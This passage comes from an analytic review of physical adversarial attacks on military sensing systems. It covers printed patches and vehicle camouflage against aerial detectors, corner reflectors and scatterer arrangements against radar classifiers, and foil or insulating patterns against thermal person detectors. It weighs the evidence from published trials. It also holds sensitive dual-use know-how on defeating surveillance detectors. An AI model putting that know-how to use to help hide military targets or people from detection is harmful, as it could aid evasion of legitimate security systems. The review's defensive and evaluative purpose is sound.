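An attacker with full knowledge reduced the classifier's accuracy by 65 percentage points, and one with no knowledge reduced it by 55, so secrecy prevented less than a sixth of the damage. Accuracy under attack was 18%, not much better than guessing among ten answers. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training images to imitate an enemy with a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

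They also tested a way to recover after a theft. The defender splits the training images into three parts, trains a model on each, and replaces the model in use if an enemy steals it. Each model is weaker because it learns from fewer images. Against an attacker with no inside knowledge, these models scored 10 to 12%, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the images. Scrambling the pixels before classification made the attacks less effective but reduced the classifier's normal accuracy by 20%.

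The experiment is a good reason not to treat secrecy as the main defence, but it is weaker evidence about how well attacks transfer between military models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 images are so alike that the attacker's substitute model became nearly a copy of the target. The attacker could also alter every pixel of a digital image, and the target only had to give one label to a centred object. A military detector may have been trained on classified footage that looks little like anything an enemy can collect, and the enemy can change only the part of the scene that a pattern covers.

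### Transfer between detectors

Results for object detectors vary far more than RAND's experiment suggests. *AdvSerial* tested a pattern computed on YOLOv2 against later YOLO versions. YOLOv8n still found 64% of the people, YOLOv10n 67% and YOLOv12n 92%. With each of six older patterns, also computed on YOLOv2, all three detectors found at least 92%.

Transfer to a different type of detector is harder to judge from the same paper. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain objects and then classifies them, whereas YOLO does both at once. In one comparison, the *AdvSerial* pattern computed on YOLOv2 succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 79% of cases. In another, patterns computed on YOLO models succeeded in 4 to 30%. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the lower ones fit better with the paper's conclusion that transfer drops sharply between detector types.

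The reported results for the pedestrian patches were more uniform. For every pairing of eight detectors, the mAP fell below 45, on a scale where the detector's output without a patch counts as 100. The table's heading contradicts the accompanying text about which detectors the team used for training and which it attacked. If the heading is right, a patch computed on YOLOv2 defeats all eight detectors, but if the text is right, YOLOv2 is merely easy to fool. The text is more likely right, because YOLOv2 was also among the easiest targets for the other attacks the team tested.

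Computing a pattern on several models at once can improve transfer, because the pattern then cannot rely on the peculiarities of any one model. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* does this with two detectors and reports large losses on others. Patches made for a different task are less effective. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for detectors lowered the mAP of five detectors by only 3 to 4 points. Adding image noise raised the loss to between 16 and 21 points, but the comparison has no figure for noise alone, so the noise may account for most of that loss.

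An attacker who can query a detector can also use its scores to improve a patch, as in the black-box method described in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026). The method worked well on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. It had a smaller but still substantial effect on YOLOS, which uses a transformer, a network design that can relate distant parts of an image to each other. The truck's owner would again need a captured drone to query the detector.

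### Newer types of detector

Transformers do not seem to be immune. Lou and colleagues computed camouflage on YOLOv3 and tested it on other detectors in a driving simulator. It reduced the average precision of Deformable-DETR, a transformer detector, from 59 to 2. The camouflage had much less effect on two stronger models. Average precision fell from 90 to 74 for DINO, a more advanced transformer detector, and from 94 to 67 for GLIP, which links parts of an image to words. *Vision Transformers* (2025) also found that patches computed on older detectors can fool transformer classifiers, but the tests were digital and did not include random patterns for comparison.

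*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) compared 11 recent models on finding one person in an image. The models were a mix of conventional detectors, open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a user describes in words, and small models that combine vision and language. Some test images showed people wearing adversarial shirts designed to fool older detectors. Each model found at least 95% of these people.

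Patches computed afresh for each model, however, defeated YOLO11s in 78% of images and RT-DETRv2, a recent transformer detector, in 62%. Among the open-vocabulary detectors, two versions of Grounding DINO failed in 64% and 55% of images, and YOLO-World in 18%. The team inserted the patches digitally and counted only images in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size. An update may therefore make an enemy's existing patterns useless, but an enemy who obtains the updated model can compute new ones.

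Some models failed by drawing no box, and others by drawing one in the wrong place. When Liang and colleagues moved from ordinary photographs to street scenes filmed from a car, the smaller Grounding DINO's rate of missing boxes fell from 49% to 9%, and its rate of misplaced boxes rose from 14% to 53%. They consider a misplaced box more dangerous, because a robot that expects a person's position will notice if it receives none. For the drone, a missing box may be the worse failure. The drone finds nothing in most of the countryside it films, so a missing box attracts no attention, but a box drawn near the truck could lead an analyst to look at the right spot.

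Defenders can also train their models on attacked images. *PBCAT* (2025) reports that patches computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN almost stopped working on a version trained this way. The retrained detectors resisted patches computed on other models better than those computed on the detectors themselves. Keeping a model secret therefore helps more when combined with such training than it did for RAND's unprotected classifier.

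### From a working attack to a failure rate

One successful pattern proves that a detector has a weakness, but estimating how often that weakness would matter requires a sample of the distances, angles, weather and models that an attacker would meet in use. In these experiments, the researchers mostly chose those conditions themselves. Taking many photographs does not make up for a narrow sample. Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 for each camouflage, but all of them showed one toy car. If an attack succeeded in all of 20 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Repeated trials with one patch in one room are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

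Researchers may also publish mainly their best results. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but failed to reproduce some others, and concluded that researchers had probably picked the best examples. Failed patterns are less likely to be published, so readers cannot tell how many attempts lay behind the successes.

Kevin Eykholt, who led the stop-sign study, later argued with Ahmed and other colleagues in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that papers tend to start at the moment of attack and skip the steps an enemy must complete first, such as gaining access to the model and studying its responses. Defenders can detect or block those steps. The paper adds that if an outsider had unlimited access to a model, the organisation would have a more serious security problem than adversarial examples. This argument applies best to attackers who must query the target model.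 The truck's owner could compute a pattern at home on a public detector, leaving nothing for the drone's operators to notice. But the owner would then have to rely on the pattern transferring to the drone's model, and could not check whether it did before the drone arrived.

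## Outdoor trials against cameras in the air

In an outdoor trial, researchers can put a printed pattern on a real vehicle and film it from overhead. Few have published such a trial, partly because it requires a vehicle, a pilot and permission to fly. The two most informative trials seem to contradict each other. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found no frame of drone video in which their patches worked as intended. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut a car detector's scores by up to 80%. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team made its patches.

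### The Jeep in the desert

Hartnett and colleagues ran the trial behind RAND's estimates about football fields and repeated detections. They hired a photographer to use a drone to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a property in Kern County, California, that had cabins, Joshua trees and harsh sunlight. The photographer recorded 22 video sequences, some with patches in the scene and some without. Most were filmed from 400 ft (about 120 m), though in some the drone climbed, descended or swooped towards the Jeep.

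The team attacked four versions of the Faster R-CNN detector. One was trained only on ordinary photographs and was useless on overhead images even without an attack. The team trained the other three further, on satellite images, on aerial photographs of cars, and on drone photographs of a Humvee, a military off-road vehicle. For each model they computed two patches, 160 and 320 pixels wide. They also inserted random patterns of the same sizes as controls.

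| Digital test, larger patch | Satellite model: mAP / recall | Aerial car model: mAP / recall | Humvee model: mAP / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 5 / 12 | 45 / 62 | 71 / 77 |
| Random pattern | 3 / 7 | 27 / 38 | 71 / 76 |
| Optimised patch | 2 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 2 / 73 |

In the RAND report on the same trial, Zhang and colleagues write that the digital attacks reduced detection to nearly zero on all three models. That is a fair description of the aerial car model but not of the Humvee model. The Humvee model's mAP fell from 71 to 2, but its recall fell only from 77 to 73, so it still drew a box around nearly every Humvee it had found before. The mAP fell because the patch also produced many false boxes. The recall figure counts up to 100 boxes per image, including low-confidence ones, so a strict confidence threshold might have removed some of the correct boxes. Even so, an operator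 would probably have seen a picture cluttered with boxes.

The clutter comes from the attack method, which Mark Lee and Zico Kolter published in 2019. It raises the detector's total loss instead of lowering the score of one chosen object. As a result, the detector draws false boxes on the patch and sometimes fails to draw boxes around other objects nearby. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch makes little sense on the roof of a vehicle that is meant to be hidden, because it replaces one detection with several in the same place. They put one on the Jeep's roof anyway so that it would appear against many backgrounds, and laid other patches on the ground along the route.

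The team printed patches on paper and fabric, in sizes from an A5 sheet to a square 4 ft wide. With the largest patch on the Jeep's roof, the models still drew a box around the Jeep and drew no false boxes on the patch. Hartnett and colleagues therefore call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". Zhang and colleagues describe a limited effect in the same footage. At an altitude of about 100 ft, patches led two of the models to mark the Jeep as two separate objects, but this effect disappeared at higher altitudes.

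These accounts can both be accurate. Hartnett and colleagues were looking for either a hidden Jeep or a cluster of false boxes on the patch, and a Jeep whose box is split in two fits neither description. Both accounts rely on example frames and give no failure rate. A split box would do little for the Jeep's owner anyway, since it still marks the right spot.

### Why the patches failed

Altitude cannot be the whole explanation, because the patches also failed on the ground. When Hartnett and colleagues used a phone to photograph the Jeep with several patches attached, the detector drew no false boxes. Printing had not destroyed the pattern, because the detector drew many false boxes on the printed patches in close-up phone photos and none on a blank wall. The desert background does not explain the failure either, since a patch inserted digitally into the desert footage worked.

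Hartnett and colleagues suspect a mismatch of scale, and their numbers support this. They designed one patch to be 160 pixels wide in satellite images with 0.30 m per pixel, equivalent to a 48 m square on the ground, but printed it 1.2 m wide, a fortieth of that width. If the drone had a wide-angle lens like the one Shrestha and colleagues simulated, the printed patch was about 11 pixels wide from 400 ft and 43 pixels wide from 100 ft. In a separate digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its intended size removed its effect.

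Expectation over transformation is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but the team used it for only one patch, optimising it at sizes from half to double the original. That patch did no better outdoors, although the range of sizes was far too narrow if the patch really shrank from 160 pixels to 11.

The trial is therefore good evidence that an attacker cannot take a published method, print the result at a convenient size and expect it to work from the air. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who prepares for the actual view. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that they tried one attack method, judged some results by eye and trained each detector for no more than eight hours on one graphics processor. Their satellite model scored an mAP of 5, against 28 for the winner of the public competition that supplied its images, and it sometimes labelled the Jeep a building.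 They reply that many real users will also rely on lightly adapted models. They conjecture that even a much larger effort would struggle to produce a patch that works in varied conditions, but they do not claim that every physical attack would fail.

### A street and a car park

Du and colleagues tested their patches under conditions much more favourable to the attacker. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on the same collection of aerial car photographs that the RAND team used, and assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector. Then they photographed the two attack sites, a side street from the tenth floor of a building (40 m up) and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They used 780 photographs of the street and 500 of the car park to compute a separate patch for each site.

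Their program pasted the patch onto every car at roughly its real size, with small random changes in size, angle, brightness and contrast, and adjusted the patch to lower the highest objectness score in the image. The patch thus had the right scale, background and objective, all of which the Jeep's patches lacked.

The roof patch was a sheet of coated paper 1.19 m by 0.84 m. For the street, the team also designed a ground pattern of three strips, each 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, that surround the car on three sides. A driver could park inside it without altering the car.

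On the street, the printed roof patches lowered the average objectness scores of a grey car and a white car by 66 to 80%, in sun and shade and while the cars were moving. In the car park, the score fell by 79% for a blue car, 49% for the grey one and 25% for the white one. The strips had done better than the roof patch in digital tests, but outdoors they lowered the scores of the two cars by only 57% and 25%. Woo and Lee suggest that strips are more sensitive to small placement errors and changes in view, while a roof patch moves with the car.

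Du and colleagues set the detector's threshold at 0.5 when they prepared their images, and many of the cars scored about 0.9 without a patch. A fall of 25% would leave such a car at 0.68, so the detector would still mark it, while a fall of 80% would leave it at 0.18, below the threshold. These are averages, though, and an average of 0.31 could mean 0.93 in a third of the frames and zero in the rest, which would still give a tracker many detections to use.

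The footage with patches lasted about three minutes on the street and 43 seconds in the car park. That is enough to show that a digital attack can carry over to a real, full-size car filmed from above when conditions favour the attacker. The truck's owner could meet some of those conditions by flying a small drone over the wood and computing a pattern from the photographs. But the owner would have to guess the height and lens of the enemy's drone, and would still not have the enemy's detector.

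### Fading with distance

Du and colleagues tested the grey and white cars in both places, parked in the sun with roof patches. At 40 m the scores fell by 75% for the grey car and 72% for the white one, but at 60 m they fell by only 49% and 25%. A weaker effect would be expected at 60 m because the patch takes up fewer pixels in the image. However, the camera, the surroundings and the pattern also changed, so height may not be the only cause.

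Richard den Hollander and colleagues in the Netherlands had already met the same problem in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020). They computed patches to hide vehicles from an aerial detector and, according to Shrestha and colleagues, found that the patches became less effective when viewed from further away. Du and colleagues point out that the Dutch team never printed the patches. Poor ink and hazy air therefore cannot explain the decline, and it is more likely that the patches worked less well because they appeared smaller in the image.

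In a later study, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf used recordings of a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and seven other vehicles, filmed from 1,000 to 4,500 m away. They added the same faint pattern across the whole of every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. They computed the pattern only from vehicles at 1,500 m, but it cut the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector by a median of more than 95% at the other distances. A pattern computed from two of the vehicles had the same effect on detection of the other seven.

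Range gave the detector almost no protection in the Dutch study, because the pattern entered the image after the camera had taken it. The attacks in the other studies faded with range because their patterns had to travel through the air and the lens, so the fading does not show that detectors are harder to fool at long range. To get the Dutch result, an attacker would need to know the detector and alter the camera's output. Van Lier and colleagues consider this unlikely against a well-protected military system but severe if it happened.

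### What an ordinary panel does

To find out how much the attack pattern itself contributes, researchers can subtract the success rate of a size-matched control:

net success = success with the attack pattern − success with the control.

New digital tests by Woo and Lee show how much it can matter to subtract the effect of a random pattern. Their YOLOv3 detector had an mAP of 56 on images of the side street. An optimised roof patch lowered it by 50 points to 6, but a random pattern of the same size also lowered it by 36 points to 20.

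| Position of the pattern | No pattern | Random pattern | Optimised pattern | Share of the fall that a random pattern also caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56 | 20 | 6 | 72% |
| On the ground on three sides | 56 | 27 | 7 | 59% |
| On the ground on two sides | 56 | 40 | 11 | 37% |

Woo and Lee conclude that the optimised patterns caused most of the damage, but their figures support this only for the two-sided version, not for the other two. The comparison between patches also depends on the score used, because those trained with simulated weather lowered objectness less than the others but lowered mAP slightly more.

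Du and colleagues tested random patterns only digitally, where a random roof panel lowered scores by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. On the street, the printed patches lowered scores by 66 to 80%, far more than the random panel, so coverage alone is unlikely to explain their effect. In the car park, however, the grey and white cars' scores fell by only 49% and 25%, no more than a random panel might have achieved. Only the blue car's score fell further, by 79%, and it was already lower than the others' before the team added the patch. Testing a printed random panel on the same roofs would have removed much of this doubt.

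Woo and Lee present physical results for the same two places, but all 11 scores and the numbers of video frames match those of Du and colleagues, whom they cite in the caption, so their paper does not supply the missing test. The two papers therefore contain one set of outdoor measurements, which a reader might count as two. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, cite Du and colleagues as evidence that the attack transfers, and Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a gap between digital and physical results.

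Shrestha and colleagues used the most thorough controls, in simulation. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector found the vehicle in the clean image and missed it when they added the patch, and they compared each patch with an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. Across four detectors, the patches succeeded in 2.9 to 6.8% of cases and the ordinary marking in 1.1 to 4.9%. After subtracting the marking's rate, the largest success rate was 2.6 percentage points. Against FCOS, one of their two patches succeeded in 5.3% of cases and the marking in 4.9%, so optimising the patch added almost nothing.

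Part of the reason is that each patch had to meet the study's printing and design constraints while attacking a segmentation model as well as a detector. An attacker willing to put a garish pattern on the roof would have more freedom, so other aerial patches could exceed the 2.6 points.

The choice of control can also change a patch's net success rate. Against a segmentation model called SegFormer-B0, the adversarial patch succeeded in 12.7% of cases, the unoptimised cargo marking in 0.1%, and a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%. The patch's net success is therefore 12.6 percentage points with the cargo marking as the control, but only 4.5 with the grey square. A trial that used both controls would be more convincing than a trial that used only one.

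The truck's owner may not care why a panel works. If a grey board hides the truck, it is cheaper than a computed pattern and requires no knowledge of the detector. The reason matters more to the drone's operators. If ordinary panels cause the misses, the operators can train the detector on partly covered vehicles. They need to test it against computed patterns only if those do clearly better than ordinary panels.

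### A whole car in printed film

A roof panel is out of view when the drone flies low and to one side, so an owner might cover the whole truck instead. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested full coverage on a full-size Peugeot 307 saloon, which they wrapped in printed film with a matt finish to reduce glare.

The researchers took the pattern from earlier work, which had optimised it for a digital model of a different car and tried it on a scale model. To make it fit, they matched the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars, then stretched and rotated the pattern separately for each part. They blended the seams and used a neural network for enlarging images to add the detail that full-size printing needs. None of these steps optimises the pattern against a detector, so each may have weakened it. A better-funded attacker could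 avoid some of the loss by scanning the real vehicle and computing the pattern for its exact shape.

Di and colleagues parked the car outdoors facing north, south, east and west in turn. They photographed it while walking around it at two distances, and again from a rooftop about two storeys up, then ran several widely used detectors on the images. The camouflage had a measurable effect, but a much weaker one than in simulation. They attribute the difference to the surroundings, the robustness of the detectors and the transfer of the pattern to another car. The rooftop photographs were meant to represent overhead surveillance, but the view from two storeys up is closer to a security camera's than to that of a drone at 100 m.

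*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) also describes a test on a full-size car, an Audi. The target was a self-driving system that uses car-mounted cameras to map its surroundings as if from above, hence "BEV", or bird's-eye view, in the title. No camera flew overhead. The team compared its camouflage with normal paint and an older adversarial pattern. This comparison is useful but does not show what an arbitrary bright pattern would do.

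Other recent "physical" tests of vehicle camouflage used miniature cars. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports tests on 1:24 models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a 1:18 model that escaped detection in 66 to 73% of cases, depending on the detector type. For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers projected overhead photographs onto a whiteboard, fixed an 18 cm printed car to it and took pictures with a phone. They thought they had too few images to calculate a reliable average precision. *VFACamou* (2026) applies similar methods to clothing that hides people from drones.

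The trials closest to aerial surveillance differ too much in design for their results to be compared on one scale. In the table, "score" means the average objectness score.

| Trial | Camera height | Pattern | Attacker's knowledge | Digital result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Mostly 120 m, some lower | Up to 1.2 × 1.2 m, on roof or ground | Full; also tried on other models | Humvee model's mAP fell from 71 to 2 | No frame worked as intended; some split boxes near 30 m |
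| Du and colleagues, street | 40 m | 1.2 × 0.8 m on roof | Full | Score fell 71% (random pattern: 29%) | Score fell 66–80% |
| Du and colleagues, street | 40 m | Three ground strips, 3.2 × 0.2 m | Full | Score fell 81% (random pattern: 22%) | Score fell 25% and 57% |
| Du and colleagues, car park | 60 m | 1.2 × 0.8 m on roof | Full | Score fell 88% (random pattern: 51%) | Score fell 25%, 49% and 79% |
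| Shrestha and colleagues | Equivalent to 21–49 m, with model vehicles | Scaled-down version of a 2 m patch | Full | Net success of at most 2.6 points on any detector | No success in 21 pairs of photographs |
| Di and colleagues | Ground and two-storey rooftop | Film over the whole car | Pattern computed for another car | Stronger than on the real car | Measurable but much weaker |

The outdoor trials with a camera well above the vehicle used only four vehicles, a Jeep and three cars. In every trial, the attacker had access to the detector.

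### How much a failed attack proves

Shrestha and colleagues followed their simulations with a small physical test on two die-cast model vehicles. They imitated a drone's view without flying by photographing the models from proportionally closer, so that each filled as many pixels as a real vehicle would. They took 24 pairs of photographs in three kinds of lighting, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the printed patch. In the 21 pairs taken at distances corresponding to the simulated heights, the detector found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the patch.

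Zero successes in 21 attempts do not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which gives 13.3% for n = 21. The simulation had predicted 12.1% for a camera almost directly overhead. At that rate, about one such test in 15 would see no success at all. The physical result is therefore compatible with a patch that does nothing and with a patch that works exactly as well as in the simulation.

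Even the 13.3% limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and photographs from one position resemble each other. If each position counts as a single attempt, the limit rises to 35%. One of the three pairs that Shrestha and colleagues excluded was a success, with the vehicle's score falling from 0.57 to 0.36. They excluded it because the camera was closer to the vehicle than at any height in the simulation, and a patch should work best at close range.

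The test also examined the kind of model that the patch had affected least. In the simulation, the patch did most of its damage to segmentation models, but the team could not measure an attack on the segmentation model it wanted to test, because that model recognised the die-cast vehicles properly in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs. Shrestha and colleagues warn readers not to cite their limit as evidence about full-size vehicles outdoors, where surfaces, haze and the movement of the aircraft differ.

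The Jeep trial is no more conclusive, because its 22 video sequences showed one vehicle at one site with patches from one method. A failed trial is evidence only against the patterns the researchers tried, and an enemy would look for the pattern that works best.

Larger trials could give more conclusive results. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need about 100 usable pairs of photographs to distinguish a 12% success rate from zero. Showing with 95% confidence that a patch succeeds less than 1% of the time would take 299 independent attempts with no successes. To be independent, those attempts would have to cover many vehicles, sites, heights and lighting conditions, and no published aerial trial has come close to doing that.

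## Radar, infrared and signal sensors

The aerial trials used ordinary cameras, but an enemy looking for a truck may also have a thermal camera on the drone, a radar satellite and receivers that pick up the driver's radio. A printed colour pattern has no effect on radar or radio receivers. To fool them, the truck's owner has to change what each one measures, such as the radar echo or the driver's voice on the radio.

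### Changing an echo

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses sideways from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes collected along its path as if one very long antenna had received them. Each pixel's brightness shows the strength of the echo from that spot. Vehicles usually look bright because they have smooth metal surfaces that meet at right angles, while a flat surface that reflects the pulse away from the radar looks dark. Ordinary paint has almost no effect on the echo. In principle, SAR keeps the same level of detail at any distance, so it lacks the protection that cameras get when distance blurs a printed patch.

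An attacker therefore has to change the energy that reaches the radar's receiver. In their RAND study, Zhang and colleagues describe adding energy by reflecting the radar's own pulses back to it or by transmitting extra ones. The simplest reflector is a corner reflector, three metal plates at right angles that send a pulse back the way it came. By their figures, one a foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 m², meaning its echo is as strong as that of a metal ball 25 m across.

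### From altered pixels to reflecting objects

Most research on these attacks uses MSTAR, a collection of radar images that US military research agencies released in the 1990s. The standard selection contains about 5,000 images of ten vehicles, each of a different type, including two tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. The test images show the same ten vehicles as the training images, from a slightly shallower angle. According to *SRAW-Attack* (2026), classifiers trained on radar images also tend to rely on the ground around the vehicle. Accuracy on MSTAR, with or without an attack, is therefore a weak predictor of how well a military system would recognize unfamiliar vehicles in new terrain.

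The first attacks on MSTAR classifiers changed pixels, which in practice would require access to the radar's own processing. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, limited the attacker to changes that reflecting objects could plausibly cause. They replaced the free choice of pixel changes with

altered image = x + I(θ₁, …, θₙ).

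Here x is the original image, and each θ is a set of seven numbers describing one added reflecting object, or scatterer, including its strength, position, length and orientation. The function I computes how these objects would appear in the radar image. The program searches for values of θ that make the classifier fail, without making any scatterer brighter than the vehicle.

This method could still produce arrangements that real reflectors could not reproduce. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), a study with the US Army Research Laboratory, found that it put scatterers in the radar shadow behind the vehicle, where a real reflector would barely show up because hardly any of the radar's energy reaches it. The researchers allowed scatterers only on the vehicle itself, where the scatterers could also move with it.

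Both teams computed a new arrangement for every image, which assumes that the attacker knows the radar's viewing direction. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, dropped this assumption. They simulated four corner reflectors facing in four directions, so that at least one would always face the radar, and looked for a single arrangement that would work from every side.

| Study | Added objects | Radar's direction | Images misclassified |
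|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 1, 2 or 3 scatterers | Known | 54%, 77% and 87% (average of eight classifiers) |
| Ye and colleagues | 1, 2 or 3 scatterers, only on the vehicle | Known | 50–89%, 72–96% and 77–100% (range across nine classifiers) |
| Lemeire and colleagues | 1 corner reflector | Known | Up to 99% |
| Lemeire and colleagues | 4 corner reflectors | Unknown | 69% |

All these results come from simulations in which the attacker had full access to the classifier. When Lemeire and colleagues arranged the four reflectors at random, still facing in four directions, the reflectors fooled the classifier in only 7% of cases. Bright objects alone therefore explain little of the attack's success, unlike in some of the camera tests, where a random panel produced most of the effect. The success rate fell to 41% with three reflectors and rose to 82% with eight, though eight would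 be harder to install and easier to notice.

Transfer between models was weaker. Peng and colleagues found that arrangements of three scatterers computed for one classifier fooled other classifiers in about 26% of cases on average, compared with about 1% for faint pixel changes of similar strength. An enemy who does not know the model would therefore fail most of the time with either method.

Even a successful attack of this kind does not hide the vehicle. The classifier receives an image already centred on a vehicle and must assign it one of ten labels. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, it labelled a rocket launcher as a tank with 97% confidence. That error would do little to protect the launcher, because a tank is also a military target.

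Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, attacked a detector instead, using radar images of ships. Their patch, which darkens part of each ship, lowered the detector's mAP from 98 to 37 and raised the share of missed ships from 4% to 41%. They suggest that a jamming transmitter could produce the same darkening, but they only edited image files and did not build one. This would be difficult because a transmitted signal can weaken an echo only if the two arrive out of step and cancel.

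Lemeire and colleagues report that all evaluations of such attacks have been simulations and that nobody has yet published a validated flight test. Their own simulation leaves out radar shadows and pulses that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. It also assumes that the attacker knows the radar's specifications and can position each reflector precisely. Reflectors in some of the computed positions might block a hatch or a moving part, and the arrangement becomes less effective if the vehicle moves relative to the reflectors or its background.

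*Tailor-Made Metasurface Camouflage* (2025), a related study, measured real echoes from a metal shape in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections. It tested how the echo changed with a metasurface, a thin sheet of small elements that control how waves reflect. This is closer to stealth technology than to an adversarial attack, because a weaker echo also makes an object harder for people to detect.

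### A reflector and a retrained model

Zhang and colleagues tested a cruder attack than these optimised arrangements. They trained a detector on MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes, then simulated a foot-wide corner reflector at the centre of each vehicle. The detector's mAP fell from 57 to 32, but it stayed at 57 when they scattered the reflectors at random around the scene. After they retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, it scored 56 on such vehicles, almost as high as without an attack.

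Another reason they consider reflectors a poor tactical choice is that reflectors create bright spots that simple software can find without AI, so the enemy may send a camera to look more closely. A large enough reflector could hide everything around it, but it would not be mobile. They conclude that recognition software does not appear to add a weakness to SAR that an enemy would exploit in operations.

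The retraining result is less reassuring against an attacker who adapts. The RAND team retrained the detector for a reflector in one predictable position, then tested it with a reflector there. Peng and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the attacker computes new arrangements against the retrained classifier.

| Training of the classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with three scatterers | Accuracy under a pixel attack |
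|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 8% | 42% |
| With pixel attacks | 97% | 11% | 87% |
| With scatterer attacks | 97% | 46% | 13% |

Training on scatterers helped considerably, but the classifier still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. Training on pixel attacks gave almost no protection against scatterers, and training on scatterers made the classifier more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Some defences are still built around pixel attacks. *ARMOR* (2026), a method for making radar recognition both robust and fast, for example, defines robustness as accuracy under a standard pixel attack. A classifier could score well by that definition and still fail when someone puts a few reflectors on a tank.

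### Patterns made of heat

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that comes from a surface, which is approximately

ε σ T⁴ + (1 − ε) σ Tₛ⁴.

The first term is the radiation the surface emits, and the second is the radiation it reflects from its surroundings. T is the temperature of the surface, Tₛ is that of the surroundings, and σ is a physical constant. Emissivity, ε, is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily the material emits heat. An attacker can therefore create a dark patch in a thermal image by cooling or insulating part of the surface, or by covering it with a low-emissivity material such as metal foil.

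By the same formula, these patterns weaken in hot weather. If the surroundings are as warm as the surface, T equals Tₛ and the total is σT⁴ whatever the emissivity, so the pattern disappears. Insulating pads also lose contrast in the heat, because their outer surface is close to air temperature and stands out only while the air is cooler than the body. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the contrast of pads hidden inside a coat faded above 30 °C, and their effect dropped quickly beyond 8 m.

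The pads' arrangement mattered more than the amount of insulation. In digital tests, the detector missed 5% of people in ordinary clothes, 38% of people with randomly placed pads and 86% of people with the same number of pads in computed positions. Even the random pads produced about two-fifths of the increase seen with computed positions. Adding more pads did not help, and in the team's earlier work, fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect.

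*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study from China's National University of Defense Technology, tested coarse patterns of foil and insulating tape on the upper body. Indoors, the patterns hid people in 94% of cases, with success falling from 98% when the camera was 2 m away to 90% at 8 m. Outdoors, success depended heavily on the background, so the team computed separate patterns for open country and for cities. They also built an array of 24 elements whose emissivity changes with an electrical signal, so that the wearer could switch between patterns.

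| Pattern | Success in open country | Success in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general | 82% | 53% |
| Fixed, for open country | 91% | 31% |
| Fixed, for cities | 69% | 80% |
| Switchable array, open-country setting | 82% | 42% |
| Switchable array, city setting | 69% | 56% |

The abstract reports success rates of up to 92% for switchable patches, but the array reached only 82% in open country and 56% in a city. The higher rates in the table are for fixed patterns, which a wearer would have to replace when moving from fields to streets. The array test also appears to have been small, since 51 images in open country and 48 in the city would produce exactly these percentages. Chen and colleagues report similar behaviour at more than 15 m, but their main text gives no success rates for that distance.

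In digital tests, the pattern computed using the YOLOv5 detector hid 81% of people from that detector but only 24% from YOLOv8, a newer detector released in 2023.

According to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), earlier infrared patches often fail when the wearer moves, the clothing creases or the camera's viewpoint changes. The paper's patches use smooth, simple shapes to avoid this problem and succeeded in 93% of physical trials. Fine patterns also work poorly at a distance because thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than ordinary ones. Patterns that use heating elements blur as the heat spreads and drain their batteries.

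All these tests involved pedestrians, whose body temperature is nearly constant. A truck is harder to disguise this way, because its engine, exhaust and tyres warm up when it drives and cool at different rates after it stops. A pattern computed for a cold, parked truck may not work an hour after the engine starts.

### Misleading the sensor or the model

An adversarial patch misleads only the model, and the sensor's measurement remains accurate. Other attacks falsify the measurement, so they would also mislead a person examining the data. Retraining the model can help against a patch, but it cannot restore information that the sensor never recorded.

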